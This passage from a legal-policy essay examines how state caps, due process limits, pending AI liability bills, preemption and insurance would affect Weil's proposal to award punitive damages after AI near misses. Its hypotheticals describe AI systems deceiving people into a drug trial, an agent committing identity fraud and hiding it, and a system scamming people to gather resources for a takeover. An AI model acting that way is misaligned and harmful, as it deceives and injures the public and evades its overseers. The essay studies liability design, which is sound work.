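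Weil can reasonably answer the first point by saying that the deployment that made the participants ill is the same conduct that created the catastrophic risk. The ratio is the bigger problem. At 9 to 1, each participant could receive $900,000, for a total of $90 million, or 4.5% of the award. That would be the result in California, and the ratio would also reduce the larger sums that Alabama and Florida allow. Abolishing Ohio's cap would therefore raise the surviving share only from 1% to 4.5%. It might not raise the share at all, because the Court suggested that 1 to 1 could be the limit where compensatory damages are substantial. That limit would leave $10 million, half of what Ohio's cap allows.

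Courts do not apply these ratios mechanically. In *Davis v. White*, a sewer company had charged families false fees, cut off their water and put liens on their homes. The Eleventh Circuit let one couple keep $450,000 in punitive damages on a claim for which the jury had awarded them $1. It considered what the company stood to gain and what the families could have lost.

The idea that potential losses count comes from *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm. TXO had tried to cheat Alliance out of valuable oil and gas rights, and Alliance would have lost far more if the scheme had worked. This seems to be the precedent Weil needs, since his award is based on harm that could have happened.

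*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes *TXO* much less useful. The widow of an Oregon smoker had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 97 times her compensatory damages. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the case. Jurors may consider such harm only when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also explained that the potential harm in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $2 billion is expected harm to people other than the plaintiff.

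The participants could still count the danger to themselves. If the catastrophe would have killed all of them, each stood to lose a life that US regulators value at about $10 million, and an award of $20 million each would be only 2 to 1. But a court would probably multiply that loss by the 0.2% chance of the catastrophe happening, because TXO had been trying to bring about the larger loss in its case and the developer had not. The potential harm to each participant would then be $20,000. Adding this to each participant's $100,000 of actual harm would raise the 9 to 1 limit on the total award from $90 million to $108 million.

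Weil could try to distinguish *Williams*. The Court worried that a company could not defend itself against claims by unknown smokers, who might have known the risks or not relied on the company's statements. A developer can contest the estimate of catastrophic risk at trial, and the victims of an uninsurable catastrophe will never bring suits of their own. This is a fair reply to the Court's reasons, but the Court's rule is broader than its reasons. Weil can take a little more hope from the later history of the case, because the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the $79.5 million again and in 2009 the US Supreme Court let it stand, though the defendant in that case had spent decades misleading smokers.

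### What the developer has left to gain from safety

The loss of 95% or more of the award matters more because the remainder does not vary with the catastrophic risk. Let q be the probability of a catastrophe, L its cost and C the total compensatory damages. Weil's award is qL. Under a cap of k times compensatory damages, the plaintiffs collect the smaller of qL and kC. Once q is greater than kC/L, the award stays at kC however dangerous the system is.

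In the clinical trial case, L is $1 trillion and C is $10 million, so Ohio's cap, with k equal to 2, takes effect at a risk of 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The system in the example has a risk of 0.2%, a hundred times higher. If the developer halves that risk, expected harm falls by $1 billion. Punitive damages would fall by the same amount without the cap, but with it they stay at $20 million. A 9 to 1 due process limit has the same effect above a risk of 0.009%.

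The developer still has a financial reason to prevent the near miss. Suppose the near miss has a 10% chance of happening. Under Ohio's cap, the developer expects to pay $3 million, which is 10% of the $30 million it would owe ($10 million in compensatory damages and $20 million in punitive damages). Halving the chance of the near miss saves it $1.5 million, even if the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the formula should instead reward reductions in uninsurable risk, even when they leave compensable harm unchanged. Defining CT as the harm expected in advance would normally help the formula do this, but it has no effect when the cap already fixes the award.

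Many precautions will reduce the risk of both small accidents and catastrophes. The developer will adopt some of them, but it values them only for the small accidents they prevent. A measure that halved both risks would save it only $1.5 million, so it would not spend $2 million on that measure, even though doing so would remove $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm.

The caps cut less from an award when the near miss is larger. In Ohio, the whole $2 billion would survive only if the participants' compensatory damages totaled at least $1 billion. Where the cap is a fixed sum per person, the number of victims matters more than the size of their losses. Suppose an AI system gathering resources for a takeover scams a million people out of $100 each, and the expected uninsurable harm is again $2 billion. Each victim's share of the award would be $2,000, far below the limits in Georgia, Florida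 and Alabama, so those caps would not reduce the award at all if the victims sued together. Ohio's cap would cut it to $200 million. A 9 to 1 due process limit would leave $900 million, and judges might allow more because each victim lost so little.

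## Changing the law so that the award can be made

Repealing a cap would not be enough to allow Weil's award. If Ohio repealed its cap, the plaintiffs in the clinical trial case would probably still collect only compensatory damages, because they could not prove malice. A statute allowing the award would need several other clauses, and the AI liability bills that legislatures have considered so far contain few of them.

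### Drafting the statute

An exemption from the cap has to define the cases it covers. One possible definition is in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if at least 100 people die, at least 500 suffer substantial injury or illness, property damage exceeds $1 billion, or critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted. If a legislature used this definition, the cap would still apply to most near misses, including the clinical trial, where 100 people fell ill and nobody died.

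A better exemption would depend on what the AI system did. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), covers injuries from conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. That includes tricking people into a drug trial, as well as many trivial cases, such as a shopping assistant that lies about a refund. But Weil's formula should give small awards in the trivial cases, provided that CT means the harm expected in advance, because the losses are small and have little connection with a catastrophe.

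A legislature could instead list dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could clearly separate these from other capabilities. The ability to attack power grids without human help is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find weaknesses in computer code is only somewhat dangerous, and many useful systems have it.

Whatever the definition, the exemption also has to lift the rules against repeated punitive awards. Otherwise Georgia's courts would still allow only one punitive award for the whole trial, and Ohio's could still deny punitive damages to later plaintiffs.

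State legislatures can lower the fault threshold, as Weil says in AXRP, because a statute overrides judge-made law. Lowering it to ordinary negligence might not help much, because plaintiffs would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and Weil expects this to be very hard while nobody knows how to build a safe system. He therefore wants strict liability as well. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence law, since a court can find the release itself careless if no one could release the system without unreasonable risk. If he is right, a negligence threshold would cover more near misses than Weil expects.

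A lower threshold would also reduce a developer's incentive to avoid testing, because under strict liability plaintiffs would not need a damning test result to qualify for punitive damages. Such a result could still increase their award by raising the jury's estimate of N, but not knowing the risk would give the developer little protection, because N also depends on what it should have known.

The statute must also authorise the jury to count unrealised risk. Without that clause, a judge might well exclude the expert evidence about catastrophes as irrelevant, and the jury would make an ordinary punitive award. The formula that Eisenberg and others fitted to past trials predicts about $66,000 for each participant, or $6.6 million in total. That is a third of what Ohio's cap already allows, so abolishing the cap might make no difference, even if the legislature also abolished the fault threshold.

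Finally, the statute should state the formula, define its terms and fix the level above which a harm counts as uninsurable, so that developers can know what they will owe before they train a system. Courts cannot settle these matters in advance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that they decide cases as they come, and that if AI capabilities increase very suddenly, the first suits may end too late to influence anyone.

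Weil suggests in AXRP that this notice might also answer much of the Supreme Court's due process concern. This is plausible, since one of the Court's objections in *BMW v. Gore* was that BMW had no fair notice of so large a penalty. *Constitutional Tort Reform* notes that in 1989, before the Court had decided whether due process limits punitive damages, it framed the question around awards made "in the absence of any express statutory limit". A formula would be a kind of statutory limit, and judges might defer to it more than to a jury's unguided choice.

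But the same article identifies four constitutional concerns in *State Farm v. Campbell*, and notice cannot resolve all of them. Announcing a 200 to 1 ratio between punitive and compensatory damages in advance does not make the ratio smaller. Notice helps even less with *Philip Morris v. Williams*, which bars juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, because a statute that openly instructed juries to do this would make the violation easier to prove.

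Weil believes adoption by even one state would be valuable. California's legislature would have the least to change, though a California statute would not help participants who fell ill in Georgia and sued there.

### Who receives the money, and in what form

If the statute doesn't specify who receives the award, the plaintiffs divide all $2 billion. Weil would send part of it to an AI safety fund. This deals with the windfall, but the cap still applies because it limits the award before anyone divides it.

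Giving a fund part of each award also creates a problem when the parties settle. Suppose the fund takes 75% of each $20 million award. A participant who wins at trial keeps $5 million, so the participant and the developer both gain from any private settlement between $5 million and $20 million that pays nothing to the fund. The developer could pay little more than a quarter of the intended charge. A legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a claim on settlements too, though the parties would then try to describe the payment as compensation for pain and suffering.

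Giving the state a share may also make the award subject to the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the clause does not limit damages in a civil suit when the government neither brought the suit nor has a right to a share. A state-run safety fund would give the government a share, so the developer could challenge the award under two constitutional provisions instead of one.

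The law professor Catherine Sharkey has proposed treating part of what juries now call punitive damages as "societal damages", which would compensate for harm the defendant did to people beyond the plaintiff and go to those people or to a fund. A loose precedent is *Dardinger v. Anthem* (2002), in which the Ohio Supreme Court sent part of a $30 million punitive award against a health insurer to a cancer research fund. Since societal damages are compensation, a cap on punitive damages should not apply to them. They suit cases in which a company has cheated thousands of customers who are not part of the lawsuit, but not an uninsurable catastrophe, which has not happened and so has caused no loss to compensate. A legislature could declare that exposure to the risk is itself an injury, but a court might well decide that the payment was still punitive damages.

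A civil penalty looks more promising. The state attorney general would sue after a near miss and ask for a penalty equal to N. Caps on punitive damages would not apply, and neither would the rule in *Williams*, because the state sues on behalf of the public. No one would have to be hurt first, so a legislature could impose the penalty for a dangerous failure that the developer discovered and contained. That would help if near misses with injured victims turn out to be rare, but the legislature would have to avoid discouraging developers from reporting such failures.

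The penalty would have to satisfy the Excessive Fines Clause, which the Court applied to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). A penalty violates the clause if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, partly because the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was only $5,000. Whether a penalty on an AI developer would survive depends on how the court measures gravity. A penalty of N is exactly proportional to the expected harm, but $2 billion may seem absurd if the court looks at the $10 million of harm that occurred or at how blameworthy the developer was. Even so, this test leaves more room for a large penalty than a single-digit ratio does.

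Existing penalties are far smaller than Weil's award in the clinical trial case. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Weil's award is 2,000 times the maximum for a first violation. Relying on the attorney general is also a weakness, because an elected official may not want to sue a large employer, whereas an injured participant with $20 million to gain will.

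### The bills

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This liability would arise only after a catastrophe, whereas Weil's award would be made before one. A large developer or its insurers could pay for 100 deaths, but after an uninsurable catastrophe there might not be enough money to pay victims what the bill entitles them to. The bill doesn't address punitive damages and leaves other state law in place, so the caps and fault thresholds for those damages would remain.

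One clause of the bill could still help the victims of a near miss. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous under the state's common law, and does not limit this to catastrophes. The clinical trial participants could cite the clause to claim strict liability in an ordinary suit, though only for compensatory damages.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, could lift some state caps on punitive damages, although it doesn't mention them. It classifies frontier models as products even when a company delivers them as a service. In Georgia, adopting the bill would settle whether an AI system is a product and so remove the $250,000 limit. It would not lift Ohio's cap, which covers product claims.

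Rhode Island's H 8052, which went to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February 2026, is the bill closest to Weil's thinking. He says in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) that he helped design SB 358, an earlier Rhode Island bill on the same model. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides what it has done, so the user has done nothing wrong and the victims may have nobody to sue. Under either bill, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been.

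When a tort requires a particular state of mind, H 8052 lets the court presume that the system had the one a human would have had. This presumption covers only the elements of the tort, so it would establish that the system committed fraud but not that the developer acted with malice. The participants in the clinical trial would therefore win their $10 million but no punitive damages. Rhode Island has no general cap on punitive damages, so the bill lacks only the clauses on fault and unrealised risk. Politics may explain their absence. Weil said on AXRP that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of offending the technology lobby, and punitive damages in the billions would offend it more than anything in this bill.

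The US Senate's AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), would let injured people sue developers in federal court for "damages, restitution, or other compensation". It does not mention punitive damages, and a court could read "other compensation" as a sign that Congress meant to exclude them. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so state caps would still apply to claims under state law. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

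Illinois SB 3444 would shield developers instead. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The clinical trial has exactly 100 victims. If their illnesses were serious, the developer could escape even compensatory damages, but with 99 victims it would owe those damages in full. The shield would affect punitive damages less under present law, because plaintiffs who can prove recklessness would both defeat the shield and meet the fault threshold for punitive damages.

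The bill's prospects look poor. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and in late March the Senate gave the committee until 24 April to act on it. OpenAI had testified in support of the bill, but *It's just a bill* (Miller 2026) reports that in May the company told the Illinois Senate it did not support the liability shield. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the bill that became law.

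### Federal preemption

Congress could also preempt a state's change to its cap by passing a federal law that overrides it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state law that lifted the cap only for AI developers would probably be barred. A law that lifted it for every activity with uninsurable risks, including research on dangerous viruses, might survive, but it would face more opposition in the legislature.

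A Senate draft reported in September would go further in some respects. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law. Weil advises including a savings clause in any such bill, stating that it does not displace tort liability, because judges sometimes read new regulation as doing so.

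Supporters of preemption say developers cannot cope with fifty different sets of rules. Weil answers that strict liability avoids this problem because it imposes no compliance requirements that could differ between states. That is true of compensatory damages, but the caps make punitive damages vary widely between states. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, and the case is strong for his own proposal because only Congress could lift every state's cap at once.

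### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would leave the caps as they are. Weil wants the required coverage to increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. A developer that could not get an affordable policy would have to stop. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* presents this as a safeguard against developers who underestimate the danger or expect no near misses.

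Insurance helps most when the harm is only slightly more than the responsible party can pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe would buy only the basic safety regime. Suppose the law required it to carry $10 billion of cover and the insurer set a premium that matched the risk. The developer would then have $15 billion at stake, and the advanced regime would be worth its price. The comprehensive regime, which is best for society, would not be worth buying until assets and cover together reached $37.5 billion.

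Insurance does not make up for the caps in the case of near misses, because an insurer charges only for what it expects to pay. In Ohio, the premium would reflect the capped award but not the rest of the $2 billion.

Even if a legislature lifted the cap, the insurer might not be allowed to pay. California and New York forbid insurance against punitive damages, reasoning that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment, while Georgia and Virginia permit it. That reasoning applies only weakly to Weil's award, which is a charge for risk and does not depend on malice. But the legislature would have to make the award insurable by statute. Otherwise the developer could pay it only from its own assets.

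Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, is optimistic about insurers as private regulators. But he also lists ways they have failed, such as underpricing risk to win customers and helping clients hide information. He would therefore limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one that its policyholders own jointly. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. This is sensible because a captive does not assess the risk independently.

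### Relying on negligence instead

Ramakrishnan's preferred route also avoids the caps, since it works through compensatory damages. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is much more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care if it chose the safer way, and it would then pay no damages.

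He adds that under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices may save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability, he argues, the lawyer can't say this, and decisions pass to businesspeople and programmers who may worry less about risk.

Both points are fair, but the incentive is too small here, as it was in his example of the three safety regimes. If the developer has $500 billion, even a guaranteed escape from liability is worth only $5 billion to it, while the safer release reduces expected harm by $40 billion.

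Weil's award would give the developer a reason to choose the safer release in this example, provided that a near miss comes first and the law lets the award stand. The award, N, is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, and the developer can pay either. If a near miss is certain, the riskier release would cost the developer $40 billion more, which equals the difference in expected harm. A cap set as a multiple of compensatory damages would make the two awards identical if the near miss did the same harm in both cases, and the developer would again have no reason to choose the safer release.
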